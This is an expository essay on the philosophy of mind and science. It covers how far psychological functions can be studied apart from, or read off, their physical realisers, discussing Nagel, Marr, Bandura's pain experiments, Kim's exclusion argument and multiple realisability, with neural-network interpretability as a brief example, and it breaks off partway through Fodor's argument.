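# Psychological properties and their physical realisers: how far a system's functions can be studied apart from its mechanisms, or read off them

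## What a psychological property and its realiser are

Psychology describes people by what they perceive, remember, want and decide. Neurophysiology describes the same people by their nerve cells, the chemicals that pass between the cells and the resulting electrical activity. Nearly everyone in both fields believes that remembering happens in the body. Yet the two descriptions share few terms, and since the 1950s philosophers and scientists have disagreed about how far researchers can pursue either field without the other. One question is whether a researcher can find out what a system does, and state laws about it, without knowing how it works inside. The other is whether someone who knew exactly how it works inside could tell from that what it does.

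Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models, are an unusually clear test of whether a system's functions can be read off its mechanisms. An engineer can read and change every number inside such a program, and no physiologist has comparable access to a brain, yet specialists still disagree about what many of the program's parts are for.

Most of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the philosophy of mind, and a small example is enough to introduce it. Anna remembers her brother's telephone number.

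### Role and realiser

A psychological property is one that a person, animal or machine has in perceiving, thinking, feeling or wanting something. Being in pain is an example, and so is Anna's remembering her brother's phone number. On one natural view, her state is a memory of the number, rather than a hope or an itch, because of its causes and effects. Reading or hearing the number caused it. Together with a wish to talk to her brother, it leads her to press certain keys in order. If someone reads the number back to her with a wrong digit, it leads her to object. This pattern of typical causes, effects on other mental states and effects on behaviour is the state's functional role.

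The realiser is the physical state or mechanism that fills the role on a given occasion and so gives the system the property. In Anna it is presumably a set of altered connections between nerve cells, though nobody can currently identify them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory in different species. Humans have memories in virtue of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and bees in virtue of their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. Implanted silicon chips might one day serve the same function. Anna's mobile phone also stores the number and fills part of the role, since it can reproduce the digits on request, but it does not react to a wrong digit or want to ring anybody. Whether the phone "remembers" as Anna does depends on how much of the role one includes in the property, and much of the later dispute about brains depends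 on the same choice.

Philosophers also distinguish types from tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of the string 1 1 2, which contains two types of numeral and three tokens. If Anna and her mother both remember the number, each has a token of the same type of mental state.

According to the type identity theory, which philosophers developed in the 1950s, each type of mental state is a type of brain state, just as water is H2O. Everything that is water is H2O and nothing else is, so there would have to be one kind of brain state that everybody who remembers a given number has and nobody else has. A physicalist can instead hold a much weaker view, called token physicalism, that each particular instance of remembering is some physical event or other.

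Functionalists define the mental state by its role. Any state that fills the role is a memory of the number, whatever it is made of. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, two early defenders of the idea, pointed to mousetraps and valve lifters, which people also classify by what they do. A functionalist can still be a physicalist and hold that whatever fills the role is physical. But functionalists typically give up the expectation that everything that fills the role belongs to one physical kind, and the argument that one mental property can have many physical bases begins from there.

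Supervenience is a weaker relation than identity. Psychological properties supervene on physical ones if there can be no psychological difference without some physical difference. If Anna remembers the number and her twin does not, then something physical must differ between them. A physical difference need not bring a psychological one, so Anna and her mother may both remember the number and still differ physically in many ways. A person *remembers* a number, rather than merely having the digits in mind, only if she learned it in the past, so two brains could in principle match exactly while only one of their owners remembers it. The relevant physical facts therefore include some history as well as the present state of the brain.

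### Three kinds of independence

Someone who calls psychology independent of neurophysiology may be making a claim about what exists. On this reading, Anna's memory is something in addition to her body, and a complete physical description of her and her past would leave it out.

The claim may instead concern explanation. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described a pedestrian who sees a car accident, runs into a telephone booth and dials a 9 and a 1. We can predict that he will dial another 1 from what he saw, what he knows about emergency numbers and what he therefore intends, without knowing anything about his muscles or nerve cells. Psychology is independent in explanation if the generalisations behind such predictions cannot be derived from the laws of a lower-level science.

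Or the claim may be advice about research: study memory by experiments on remembering, and do not wait for the physiologists.

In 1974 the biologist Francisco Ayala drew the same distinctions by separating three kinds of reductionism, each of which denies one kind of independence. According to the summary in Counterbalance's *Three Types Of Reductionism*, ontological reductionism is the view that complex entities are nothing but complex organisations of simpler ones. Epistemological reductionism is the claim that the laws and theories at higher levels of complexity can be derived entirely from those at lower levels. Methodological reductionism is mainly a research strategy of studying wholes through their parts. The psychologist Albert Bandura, in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, defines methodological reductionism more strongly, as the expectation that research on lower-level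 processes will ultimately explain the higher-level ones. His definition is close to the epistemological thesis, and the two kinds are easier to assess if "methodological" refers only to the choice of what to study.

A person can accept one thesis and reject the others. Bandura accepts ontological reductionism but rejects epistemological reductionism, since he claims that neurophysiology constrains psychology but that psychological laws cannot be derived from it. One can also consistently think that psychological laws will never follow from neural ones and that recording from brains is still the quickest way to discover which psychological theory is true.

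### What it takes to derive one science from another

The epistemological thesis needs an account of "derive", and most later discussion starts from the one that the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science*, published in 1961. His main example is heat. Thermodynamics contains a law for ideal gases:

pV = kT

Here p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature, and k a constant for a given mass of gas. Mechanics has laws about pressure and volume and none about temperature, so the law looks out of its reach. Suppose, however, that a gas consists of a great many tiny, perfectly elastic balls that obey Newton's laws and exert forces only when they hit one another or the walls. Suppose also that, within limits that the total energy sets, any ball is as likely to have one combination of position and velocity as any other. Pressure is then the average effect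 of the balls striking the walls, and it follows that

pV = 2E/3

where E is the kinetic energy of the molecules. (Nagel calls E the mean kinetic energy. Strictly the equation needs the total, but for a fixed amount of gas the two differ only by a constant factor.) The two equations have the same left-hand side. If one now adds the postulate that kT = 2E/3, the gas law follows by substitution.

Nagel drew two conditions from this. The first, connectability, requires assumptions that link each term found in the higher-level science but not the lower-level one, here "temperature", to terms of the lower-level science. These assumptions are needed because, apart from some irrelevant exceptions, a valid deduction cannot end in a statement about temperature if none of its premises mention temperature. The second, derivability, requires that the laws of the higher-level science follow logically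 from the lower-level theory together with those links.

Nagel thought that the link could be either a convention that ties the theory to measurement or a factual hypothesis, depending on how a physicist sets out the theory. The link does not state what a word means, since people who say that the milk is at 10 °C are not talking about molecules. Later writers call such links bridge laws.

Meeting the first condition does not guarantee the second. A link may run in one direction only, so that the higher-level state A occurs whenever the lower-level state B does, but also occurs without B. Then B cannot simply replace A in a law, and the derivation may fail. Even a two-way link may not be enough. The encyclopedia entry *Reduction* cites the philosopher Lawrence Sklar's example of a known law that correlates how well a material conducts heat with how well it conducts electricity, but does not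 allow the theory of one to be reduced to the theory of the other. The entry also warns that the usual identification of temperature with mean molecular kinetic energy is "deeply problematic" and that the full reduction of thermodynamics is much more complex than Nagel's fragment. The gas law shows the form of a reduction, but it is a simplified case even within physics.

In Anna's case, the law to be reduced might be that people who repeat a new number to themselves remember it longer than people who are distracted. A neuroscientist would need to find neural conditions for repeating the number, remembering it and being distracted, and then show that the law follows from a theory of nerve cells. Anna's memory would still be real if the reduction succeeded. Nagel considered the objection that a headache is not an arrangement of particles in someone's skull, and replied that a physiological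 account of headaches would explain when they occur and leave them just as real as before.

He also insisted that reducibility is relative to the theories of a particular date. Thermodynamics reduces to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but not to the mechanics of 1700. A claim that psychology can or cannot be reduced to neuroscience is therefore incomplete until we specify which psychology and which neuroscience. Reducibility also would not settle how to do research, since one science can depend on another for its explanation and still be investigated independently. Nagel wrote that even if biology were reducible to quantum mechanics, gene theory might remain the better tool for studying inheritance, because the more general theory can be too cumbersome to apply or may not lead to useful ideas about the problem.

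### Marr's levels

There is usually a procedure between a function and its realiser, and Nagel's scheme has no special place for it. The vision scientist David Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four "nearly independent" levels at which one has to understand the central nervous system. His later book *Vision* has three, which became the standard version: what the system computes and why, the algorithm it uses (the sequence of steps and the representation of the data they work on), and the hardware that carries it out.

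A cash register shows the difference. It computes the sum of the prices because addition meets the shop's requirements. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Multiplication would not work, since one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero. The algorithm might be the one children learn at school, which adds the digits column by column and carries, or it might convert the prices to binary and add those. The hardware might be toothed wheels or a chip. Both can run the school method, and a chip can also run the binary one.

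Marr thought that the levels were connected. In his 1976 account, the problem generally determines the nature of the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms. A physiologist who learns what nerve cells can and cannot do therefore learns something about which algorithms are plausible, but rather little about what the system is for.

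In Anna's case the computation is to give back the same digits in the same order after a delay. She might repeat them silently, break the number into two or three familiar chunks, or use a rule ("mine, with the last two digits swapped"). When they work, these algorithms all give the same answer, but they differ in how long they take and in the mistakes they produce. "Mechanism" can thus mean Anna's algorithm or the cells that carry it out, and someone may know a great deal about either and almost nothing about the other.

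### Neural networks

The gap between those two is widest in an artificial neural network, because engineers know the hardware and every step of the arithmetic but often cannot say what algorithm the arithmetic carries out. A network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as "replace anything negative with zero". If the numbers 3 and 4 arrive and the weights are 2 and −1, the total is 2 and the unit passes on 2; with weights of 1 and −1, the total is −1 and the unit passes on 0. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and a layer produces a list of activations. Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. Training usually starts from random weights, measures on many examples how far the output is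 from the desired output, and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers record a unit by noting its activation for a given input. They intervene on it by overwriting the activation with a value they choose, letting the later layers compute from there, and seeing how the output changes.

### Two inferences

Suppose Anna and a trained network can both repeat a seven-digit number after a ten-second pause. A psychologist who argues from function to mechanism infers from this performance what happens inside them. Correct answers alone support few conclusions, since silent repetition, grouping the digits into chunks, or using a rule to produce them would all give the same result. Errors are more informative. If Anna tends to confuse digits whose names sound alike, it becomes more likely that she stores them as sounds than as written shapes. But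 this is a conclusion about her algorithm, and we would still know little about which cells carry it out.

Researchers can also try to infer function from mechanism. A physiologist might find a cell that fires throughout the pause, or an engineer might find a unit whose activation stays high. The cell or unit might be holding a digit, tracking elapsed time or preparing the first keypress, and the recording alone is consistent with all three. If recall fails when the engineer sets the unit to zero, then recall depends on the unit, but it may still be unclear what the unit contributes. Cutting the computer's power cable would also stop recall, even though the cable doesn't store the number.

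If psychological properties supervene on physical ones, the complete physical facts settle whether Anna remembers, but supervenience supplies no method for working out from those facts whether she does. Inferring a mechanism from its function and inferring a function from its mechanism can also fail for different reasons. If one function can have many realisers, knowing the function does not identify the mechanism, though each realiser might still be easy to interpret once somebody could examine it. Inferring function from mechanism is difficult when the same cell or unit does different things in different settings, which could happen even if every function had only one realiser.

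## Bandura's claim that psychology is bound by neurophysiology but not derived from it

Albert Bandura was a Stanford psychologist who studied how people's beliefs about their own abilities affect what they do. In *Social Cognitive Theory: An Agentic Perspective*, a 2001 article in the Annual Review of Psychology, he wrote that psychological principles "cannot violate the neurophysiological capabilities of the systems that subserve them" but "need to be pursued in their own right".

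Hardly anyone disputes the first sentence. A nerve cell needs about a millisecond for a single impulse, so a theory must be false if it says that people recognise a face in a tenth of a second by comparing it with ten thousand remembered faces, one after another. The second sentence is harder to assess because Bandura meant it both as advice about research and as a claim about explanation, and his arguments for one are much stronger than his arguments for the other.

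Bandura had two groups of opponents. The first were researchers who expected biology to absorb psychology. In 2007 he complained that many of them regard work on lower-level processes as the really fundamental science and are sceptical of research on people and their social lives. The second were eliminative materialists, who hold that beliefs and goals do not exist. They expect a mature neuroscience to drop these concepts, as chemistry dropped phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things. In *Social Cognitive Theory of Personality*, Bandura (1999) reported that many connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, had come to accept this view.

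Bandura called the comparison of beliefs and goals with phlogiston sophistry. Nobody had evidence for phlogiston, he argued, and it explained and predicted nothing, whereas people's beliefs and goals account for differences in their behaviour and help therapists to change it. This underrates the phlogiston theory, which Joseph Priestley used to predict, correctly, that he could turn lead oxide back into lead by heating it in the gas we now call hydrogen. A concept can be useful for decades and still refer to nothing, so the usefulness of the concepts of belief and goal does not prove that beliefs or goals exist. Eliminativists must still explain, however, why treatments that aim at people's beliefs so often work.

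In the same passage, Bandura allowed that such factors might be translated into another theoretical language and refined there, as long as nobody eliminated them. This concedes a lot, because a translation from psychological terms into neural ones would supply the links that Nagel's condition of connectability requires.

### The missing vocabulary

Bandura's main argument starts in the classroom. A teacher has to decide how abstract and how difficult to make the material, in what form to present it, how to get pupils to attend to it, and whether they should work alone, together or in competition. Knowing which brain circuits are active in learning helps very little with any of this. The 1999 chapter gives a reason, which comes to the following:

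1. The laws of effective teaching use terms such as "cooperative" and "challenging".
2. Neurophysiological theory has no such terms, because social and instructional conditions are not part of its subject matter.
3. Nobody can derive a law from a theory that lacks the law's terms.
4. So nobody can derive the laws of effective teaching from neurophysiology.

The first two premises are true. The third is true only if one may not add linking assumptions to the theory, and under that restriction the gas law would not follow from mechanics either. Bandura knew this, because he cites Nagel's two conditions in the 2007 article. There he makes a stronger claim, that the concepts of psychology have no counterparts in physics or chemistry. If that were true, the argument would succeed, but he does not argue for it. That today's theory has no word for something is poor evidence that no combination of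 its words could pick the thing out. He has also shifted from neurophysiology, the science he set out to discuss, to physics and chemistry. A psychological concept with no counterpart in chemistry might still have one in neurophysiology.

The same examples support a better argument. Cooperative learning depends on how several pupils divide up a task, what they say to one another and what the teacher rewards, so it does not take place inside any one brain. Bandura's other example, in the 2001 article, was Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. A map of the circuits active in King's brain as he spoke would do little to explain why the speech moved people or what it led them to do. That depends in large part on the listeners and what they had lived through before they came to Washington in August 1963. Even a complete theory of the nervous system would leave out these facts about the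 pupils, the teacher and the listeners.

The laws of teaching do not follow from neurophysiology alone, but the date of the next solar eclipse does not follow from Newton's laws alone either. An astronomer also needs the present positions and speeds of the sun, earth and moon, and nobody concludes from this that eclipses have laws of their own. Facts about classrooms might likewise be further information to combine with a neural theory. Bandura would have to show that the generalisation about cooperative learning could not be derived even from the neural theory together with a full physical description of every classroom. One plausible reason is that cooperative classrooms differ so much in language, size, seating and subject that no physical description would group them together. This is the argument from multiple realisability, which Bandura does not develop in these passages.

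Without it, the classroom example supports a division of labour between psychology and neurobiology. Someone who wants to improve the teaching of fractions by next year should compare ways of teaching them. Bandura wrote that a full explanation of learning must include both psychosocial and neurobiological principles, as one would expect if the two fields explain different aspects of the same process.

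### Emergence and the fluidity of water

Bandura's second, more ambitious argument is that each level of complexity, from atoms through cells and persons to societies, has new properties that "must be explained in their own right". He wrote in 2001 that a reductionist would have to go down through biology and chemistry to subatomic particles, and would not find the laws of human behaviour at any of these levels.

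Bandura borrowed an analogy from the philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge to explain how a new property can arise. Hydrogen and oxygen interact to form water, whose fluidity, viscosity and transparency are not simply the sum of their separate properties. On this view, thought emerges from the brain as fluidity emerges from molecules.

The trouble is that physicists can explain fluidity from below. A water molecule is slightly positive at its hydrogen atoms and slightly negative at its oxygen atom, so neighbouring molecules attract one another. In ice these attractions keep each molecule in its place. In the liquid the molecules move fast enough to break the bonds and form new ones within trillionths of a second, and one layer of molecules can slide past the next. Viscosity measures how strongly the layers resist. To calculate it, researchers simulate a few hundred molecules or more that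 obey Newton's laws and a rule for the forces between them. The random jostling produces small internal stresses that come and go, and statistical mechanics relates the viscosity, η, to how large the stresses are and how long they last:

η = (V / k_BT) ∫ ⟨σ(0)σ(t)⟩ dt

V is the volume of the sample, T is its absolute temperature, and k_B is a constant of nature. σ(t) is the sideways stress at time t, the angle brackets mean an average over many starting moments, and the integral runs from zero to infinity. The liquid is runny if the stresses vanish almost at once, and thicker, like honey, if they last longer.

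This is not a pure deduction from hydrogen and oxygen, because researchers usually adjust the force rule until the simulation matches some measured properties of water. Computing the forces from quantum mechanics instead takes far more computing and involves its own approximations. Still, researchers can work out how fluid a collection of molecules is from the molecules and their interactions, even though no single molecule is fluid, so a property can be new at the higher level and also derivable from the lower one.

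The philosopher C. D. Broad defended a stronger notion of emergence. He argued in 1925 that nobody could have deduced the properties of silver chloride, however much they knew about silver and chlorine separately and in their other compounds. Within a few years physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain why atoms bond, and chemistry has not been a promising place to look for Broad's kind of emergence since. Bandura needs something like Broad's kind to reach his conclusion, but his example is of the ordinary kind. We cannot in practice derive human behaviour from particle physics. The same is true of next month's weather in Bergen, and meteorologists do not infer that the weather has emergent laws that physics could never yield.

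Bandura's appeal to emergence also led him to waver about what exists. In the handbook chapter, and in his 1999 article *Social cognitive theory*, which has the same title as the 2001 article, he wrote that thoughts are brain activities but are "not ontologically reducible". By 2007 he endorsed ontological reductionism in Ayala's sense. The two positions are compatible if he meant in 1999 only that a brain has properties its cells lack. That view is sensible, but it does not show that psychological laws cannot be derived from neurophysiology.

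### Software and drivers

The third argument is the shortest. "Agentic software", Bandura wrote in the handbook chapter, does not reduce to biological hardware, because each has its own principles. By "agentic" he meant whatever enables people to act intentionally, with plans and standards of their own. In 2007 he used a television instead: someone who understands how the set produces a picture has not thereby explained the programmes. (He was otherwise no friend of computer metaphors. He thought that psychologists who modelled the mind on a computer had left out the person who does the thinking.)

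If "hardware" means the design of the machine, Bandura is right, since nobody can tell from a laptop's circuit diagram whether its owner uses it for tax returns or chess. But if it means the laptop's complete current physical state, including the charges in its memory, the program is part of that state, and an engineer with enough time could work out from it what the machine will display next. Brains have no separate step for loading software. Learning changes the connections between cells, so what a person has learned is part of the physical state of her brain. We will not learn what Anna believes from a general theory of nerve cells, but we might from a complete description of her brain and her history.

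The comparison with software is stronger when applied to explanation. If two laptops with different chips sort the same list of names alphabetically, the sorting method explains both results, while separate accounts of the chips would obscure what the two cases have in common. This supports independence of explanation, but it depends on the same method running on different chips. It is therefore another argument from multiple realisability, and the analogy alone cannot show whether brains are like that.

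The fourth argument is that people control their nerve cells only indirectly. They do things that they know have certain effects, and their nerve cells change as a result, even though most people know little about these cells. Bandura called this second-order control and compared it to driving. A driver controls what happens in the engine by steering, changing gear and braking, without knowing anything about combustion.

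Taken literally, the analogy implies that the mind is separate from the brain, like a soul, because a driver is separate from the car and can leave it. But Bandura insists that a person's thoughts are activities of her brain. The driver must therefore correspond to some brain processes and the engine to others, and a neuroscientist can study how the first affect the second. The analogy still shows that useful knowledge of a system need not include its mechanism. People can learn and teach driving without knowing how engines work, because the pedals and the wheel have reliable effects. Psychologists can likewise look for the reliable effects of instruction, practice or encouragement. This supports only a division of labour, in which psychologists still need neuroscientists when those effects fail, as a driver needs a mechanic when the car will not start.

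### Self-efficacy and the body's own opioids

Bandura also studied physiology himself. In the 1980s he and his colleagues ran experiments on whether *perceived self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do what a situation demands, affects the body's endogenous opioids. These are substances the body makes that relieve pain in much the same way as morphine.

The experiments used naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. If a mental technique helps people bear pain and naloxone removes the benefit, the technique was probably working through opioids. If some benefit remains, another mechanism must be contributing.

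In *Perceived Self-Efficacy and Pain Control* (1987), Bandura, O'Leary and colleagues divided volunteers into three groups. One group learned cognitive methods of controlling pain, another received a placebo, and the third received neither. The experimenters then injected the volunteers with either naloxone or saline and measured at intervals how long they could endure pain.

The training raised people's confidence both that they could withstand pain and that they could reduce it. The placebo raised only their confidence that they could withstand it, and neither kind of confidence changed in people who received no treatment. In every group, people who were more confident of withstanding the pain held out longer. Trained people who had received naloxone tolerated less than trained people who had received salt solution, so opioids seem to have produced part of the training's effect. But trained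 people still improved somewhat with their opioids blocked, and the experimenters concluded that cognitive control of pain also works by a non-opioid route. The more strongly people believed that they could reduce their pain, the greater the opioid activity appeared to be.

A second experiment found opioid activity in people whose confidence had fallen sharply. Bandura, Cioffi and colleagues (1988), in *Perceived Self-Efficacy in Coping With Cognitive Stressors and Opioid Activation*, recruited 12 men and 28 women from a college population. Each first held a hand in ice water for as long as possible, on average 69 seconds. They then did mental arithmetic for 18 minutes. Half worked at their own pace. Each of the others got the same problems in the same order as one of the self-paced people, but too fast to keep up. Before the arithmetic, the participants' average confidence in solving such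 problems was 67 on a 100-point scale. Afterwards it was 87 in the self-paced group and 23 in the rushed group.

Half of each group then received 10 milligrams of naloxone and the other half salt solution, which made four groups of ten. Neither the nurse nor the tester knew who had received which. Everybody put a hand back into the ice water after 5, 15 and 30 minutes. Among the confident people, naloxone made no significant difference. Among those who had lost confidence, the salt solution group tolerated considerably more pain at 15 and 30 minutes than both the naloxone group and their own level before the arithmetic. Bandura and colleagues concluded that the stress of failing to cope had released opioids, which dulled the pain.

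The groups were small, and they were not strictly random, because the experimenters moved two people whose confidence had changed in the opposite direction to the one intended into the group that matched it. The rushed people, who had lost confidence, had also just spent 18 minutes under time pressure and reported more than twice as much stress as the others, so the design cannot separate the effect of lower confidence from that of the pressure that caused it.

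Unlike Bandura's analogies, the two experiments bear directly on the argument. In 1987 opioid activity went with a strong belief that one could reduce one's pain, and in 1988 with feeling overwhelmed by arithmetic. The results do not conflict, since the beliefs are about different things, but a physiologist who measured only the opioids could not have told whether the person was coping well or badly. The psychological generalisation also seems to have held, though more weakly, when naloxone blocked the opioids. In 1988, confidence in withstanding pain correlated with endurance at 0.65 in people given salt solution and at 0.35 in those given naloxone, although the second figure falls just short of conventional significance. This fits Bandura's two sentences rather well: the physiology limits how much a belief can do, and one can study what the belief does without knowing the physiology.

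Later work has supported the psychological finding better than the chemical explanation. Bruehl, Carlson and colleagues (1996), in *Psychological Coping with Acute Pain*, applied painful pressure to 58 men for a minute, once after a placebo and once after naltrexone, another drug that blocks opioids. Men inclined to "blunting", which means coping with a threat by turning their attention away from it, reported less pain. If this kind of coping worked through opioids, the drug should have weakened the link, but the link was stronger under the drug. Al'Absi, Nakajima and Bruehl (2021), in *Stress and pain*, wrote that researchers had still not reliably demonstrated in humans the mechanisms of pain relief from stress, the effect that the 1988 experiment seemed to show. Psychologists have nevertheless been able to study the effects of confidence without first settling the chemistry. *An Integrative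 Review of the Influence of Expectancies on Pain* reports that expectations of self-efficacy have consistently predicted how hard people try to cope with pain and how much of it they tolerate.

### Downward causation and the exclusion argument

Bandura described experiments like these as cases of the mind acting on the brain. He took the idea from the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who held that conscious thought arises from brain activity and in turn governs it. Sperry called this downward causation and illustrated it with a wheel rolling downhill. The molecules in the rim go round because the wheel does, although none of them breaks any law of physics.

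The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought this position was unstable, and developed his objection over several decades, notably in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Bandura can say that Anna's confidence is a brain event and that brain events have effects. Kim's objection concerns properties: does the event have its effects *because* it is a case of confidence? The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her singing has a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and would have broken even if the words had been nonsense.

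Suppose that Anna has learned the methods of pain control and puts her hand in the ice water. Kim's argument then runs as follows:

1. Anna's confidence that she can reduce the pain causes her brain to release opioids. (This is the claim under test.)
2. Her confidence supervenes on the physical facts, so some neural property, P, realises it on this occasion.
3. Confidence is not the same property as P. (Otherwise psychology would reduce to neuroscience after all.)
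4. Any physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time. The release of opioids is a physical event, and P, we may suppose, is its sufficient cause.
5. An event with one sufficient cause at a time has no other cause at that time, unless it is overdetermined, as when two marksmen fire at once and either bullet would have killed.
6. The release of opioids is not overdetermined in this way. Confidence and P are not like two marksmen who happened to fire together, since P brings the confidence with it.
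7. Therefore P causes the release and Anna's confidence does not, which contradicts step 1.

Kim argued similarly against the idea that one thought causes another. He reasoned that the second thought also has a neural realiser, and that the only way to bring about a thought is to bring about one of its realisers.

He preferred giving up step 3 to concluding that beliefs have no effects. He proposed that we define confidence by its functional role, find out what fills that role in Anna, and credit her confidence with exactly the causal powers of that realiser. He thought this would work for beliefs and intentions, but not for the way experiences feel. If the realisers in Anna and her mother differ, however, "confidence" may name no single causal power that they share, and general laws about confidence then become harder to understand.

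Many critics think the argument proves too much. Hearts and genes also have physical realisers, so if causal power always belongs to the realiser, hearts do not pump blood. Ned Block pressed this point, adding that causal power would drain away altogether if physics had no bottom level. Kim replied that a property such as having a certain structure of parts belongs to the whole organ, and that its powers do not compete with those of any single part. Whether this reply also saves psychological properties depends on whether they are structural properties of brains, which is the issue at step 3.

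### Proportionality and intervention

There are two influential replies to step 5. Stephen Yablo, in *Mental Causation* (1992), imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It is shown a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's reasoning its being red would then have no causal role. That is absurd, since the pigeon has learned to respond to red and would have pecked at a crimson triangle too.

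Yablo argues that scarlet and red do not compete as causes, because being scarlet is one way of being red. When several such properties are candidates, the one that is *proportional* to the effect has the best claim to be the cause. A proportional property includes everything the effect needed and leaves out detail that made no difference. "Coloured" is too general, because the pigeon ignores blue triangles, and "scarlet" is too specific. Suppose Anna would still have released opioids if her confidence had had a slightly different neural realiser. Then P is like scarlet and confidence is like red, so confidence has the better claim to be the cause.

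One objection to Yablo is that scarlet and crimson are both red and differ only in colour, while it is much less clear that two neural states are related to confidence in this way. Another is that proportionality distinguishes good explanations from clumsy ones, and that the scarlet of the triangle did still cause the pigeon to peck. Even if Yablo is right on both counts, whether confidence is the proportional cause of anything remains an empirical matter. If only some of the neural states that realise confidence release opioids, the proportional cause would be narrower than confidence and might have no name in psychology. The naloxone experiments do not settle this, because Bandura and his colleagues measured beliefs and blocked opioids but did not record the neural states in between.

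James Woodward's reply starts from a different account of causation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he proposed, roughly, that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention changes X in a way that can affect Y only through X. The standard example is tossing a coin to decide who receives a drug, since the coin has no effect on anyone's health except through the drug. By this test, a neural property and a psychological property can both be causes of the same event. Anna's tolerance of pain would change if we intervened on her confidence, and it would also change if we intervened on the relevant cells. These two facts are compatible, so step 5 is unsupported.

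This suits Bandura better than Sperry's language does. In the handbook chapter he defines causation as "functional dependence between events", and the experiments on pain were attempts to establish such dependence.

Michael Baumgartner, in papers from 2009 onwards, argued that the problem returns under Woodward's definition. Nobody can change Anna's confidence without changing something physical, normally in her brain. Whatever lowers her confidence therefore also alters or replaces P, which is also a cause of the opioid release. The effect may then come through P rather than through her confidence, and if so, the experimenter has not intervened on her confidence in Woodward's sense. Woodward replied that it makes sense to hold other causes fixed only when they can vary separately from the one being tested. A drug trial must keep diet from differing between the groups, but no trial could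 keep a patient's brain fixed while changing her mental state. He amended the definition accordingly.

With the amendment, experiments can show that confidence is a cause. Baumgartner objects that the results would have been the same if confidence had merely accompanied P and done nothing. Woodward thinks the experiments leave nothing out, because once we know what would change under which interventions, we know the causal facts. Kim thought that a cause must also produce its effect. Bandura defined causation as dependence, but he used the language of production when he said that consciousness enlists and regulates the activity of the brain. His experiments are evidence of dependence, but they don't show whether confidence produces its effects in Kim's sense.

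## The argument that one mental property can have many physical bases

In both his classroom and laptop examples, Bandura assumed, without defending it, that two people or two classrooms can be alike psychologically but have little in common physically. Philosophers of mind had been defending this premise since the 1960s. Hilary Putnam used it against the type identity theory in *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published in 1967 under another title.

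Putnam reasoned that if pain is a type of brain state, there must be one physical and chemical state that a creature's brain is in when, and only when, the creature feels pain. He assumed that mammals, reptiles and molluscs such as octopuses all feel pain, so the state must be possible in the brains of all three. It must also be impossible in the brain of any creature that cannot feel pain, and if animals on other planets feel pain, it must be possible in their brains too.

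Putnam allowed that pain might have the same physical basis in every species that feels it. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have almost the same structure, so evolution might also have produced the same physical basis for pain more than once. But identity theorists say that every mental state is a brain state, so one counterexample would refute them. Putnam thought it extremely likely that hunger, for example, has a different physical basis in mammals and octopuses.

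The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in a form close to this:

1. At least some mental properties can have realisers of different physical kinds.
2. If a mental property can have realisers of different physical kinds, it is not identical to any one of those kinds.
3. Therefore at least some mental properties are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. Putnam presented the first premise as the more plausible of two empirical hypotheses. We call an animal thirsty because it looks for water and stops looking once it has drunk enough. If two animals both behave this way, we have some reason to think that their internal states are related to one another and to behaviour in similar ways, but much less reason to think that those states are physically similar.

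Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, and he explained this with an idea from the theory of computing: a table that gives, for every combination of an internal state and a set of sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and each movement. If an animal in state A burns its skin, the table might give a 95% chance that it pulls away and enters state B. The table does not specify what A and B consist of, so a person and an octopus could both fit it.

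### How much variation the argument needs

The first premise can be a claim about what is possible or about what exists. Philosophers who argue from possibility often imagine a silicon robot that feels pain but has no nerve cells. If identity theorists hold that pain is a brain state as a matter of natural law, the possibility of such a robot would refute them even if nobody ever builds one. But they can deny that the robot would feel anything, and imagining it more vividly seems unlikely to settle the matter. Philosophers who argue from actual animals avoid this problem, but they need evidence from physiology.

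The variation can also occur on different scales. Realisers may differ between species, as Putnam supposed, or between members of one species. Ned Block, in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996), gives reading as an example of something that different people's brains do differently. Realisers may also change within one person, as when someone loses an ability through brain injury and regains it with a different neural basis. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that even one brain at one moment might have several ways of being in the same mental state.

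If the physical realisers of pain differ only between species, human pain may still be a single brain state, but it is not one if they also differ between people or within one person over time.

### Fodor's extension to scientific laws

The identity theory is about what mental states are. Jerry Fodor turned the argument against reduction in Nagel's sense. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used "special science" for any science other than basic physics. Suppose that one of them contains the law

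S1 → S2

which means that situations of type S1 bring about situations of type S2. The usual way to derive it from physics requires two bridge laws and a physical law:

S1 ↔ P

S2 ↔ Q

P → Q

The double arrow means that, as a matter of law, the two properties always occur together.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. When two kinds of money have the same official value but people would rather own one of them, that kind disappears from circulation. In the United States, people spent the copper-nickel quarters that the Mint introduced in 1965 and hoarded the silver ones. In New Netherland, the Dutch colony around what is now New York, the authorities complained in 1641 that people were paying with rough shell beads while the well-polished ones vanished.

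Each of these payments was a physical event, and physics could in principle explain it. But some involved metal discs and others strings of beads, and a payment can also be a signature on a cheque. In place of P and Q, the bridge principles therefore need lists:

S1 ↔ P1 or P2 or … or Pn

S2 ↔ Q1 or Q2 or … or Qn

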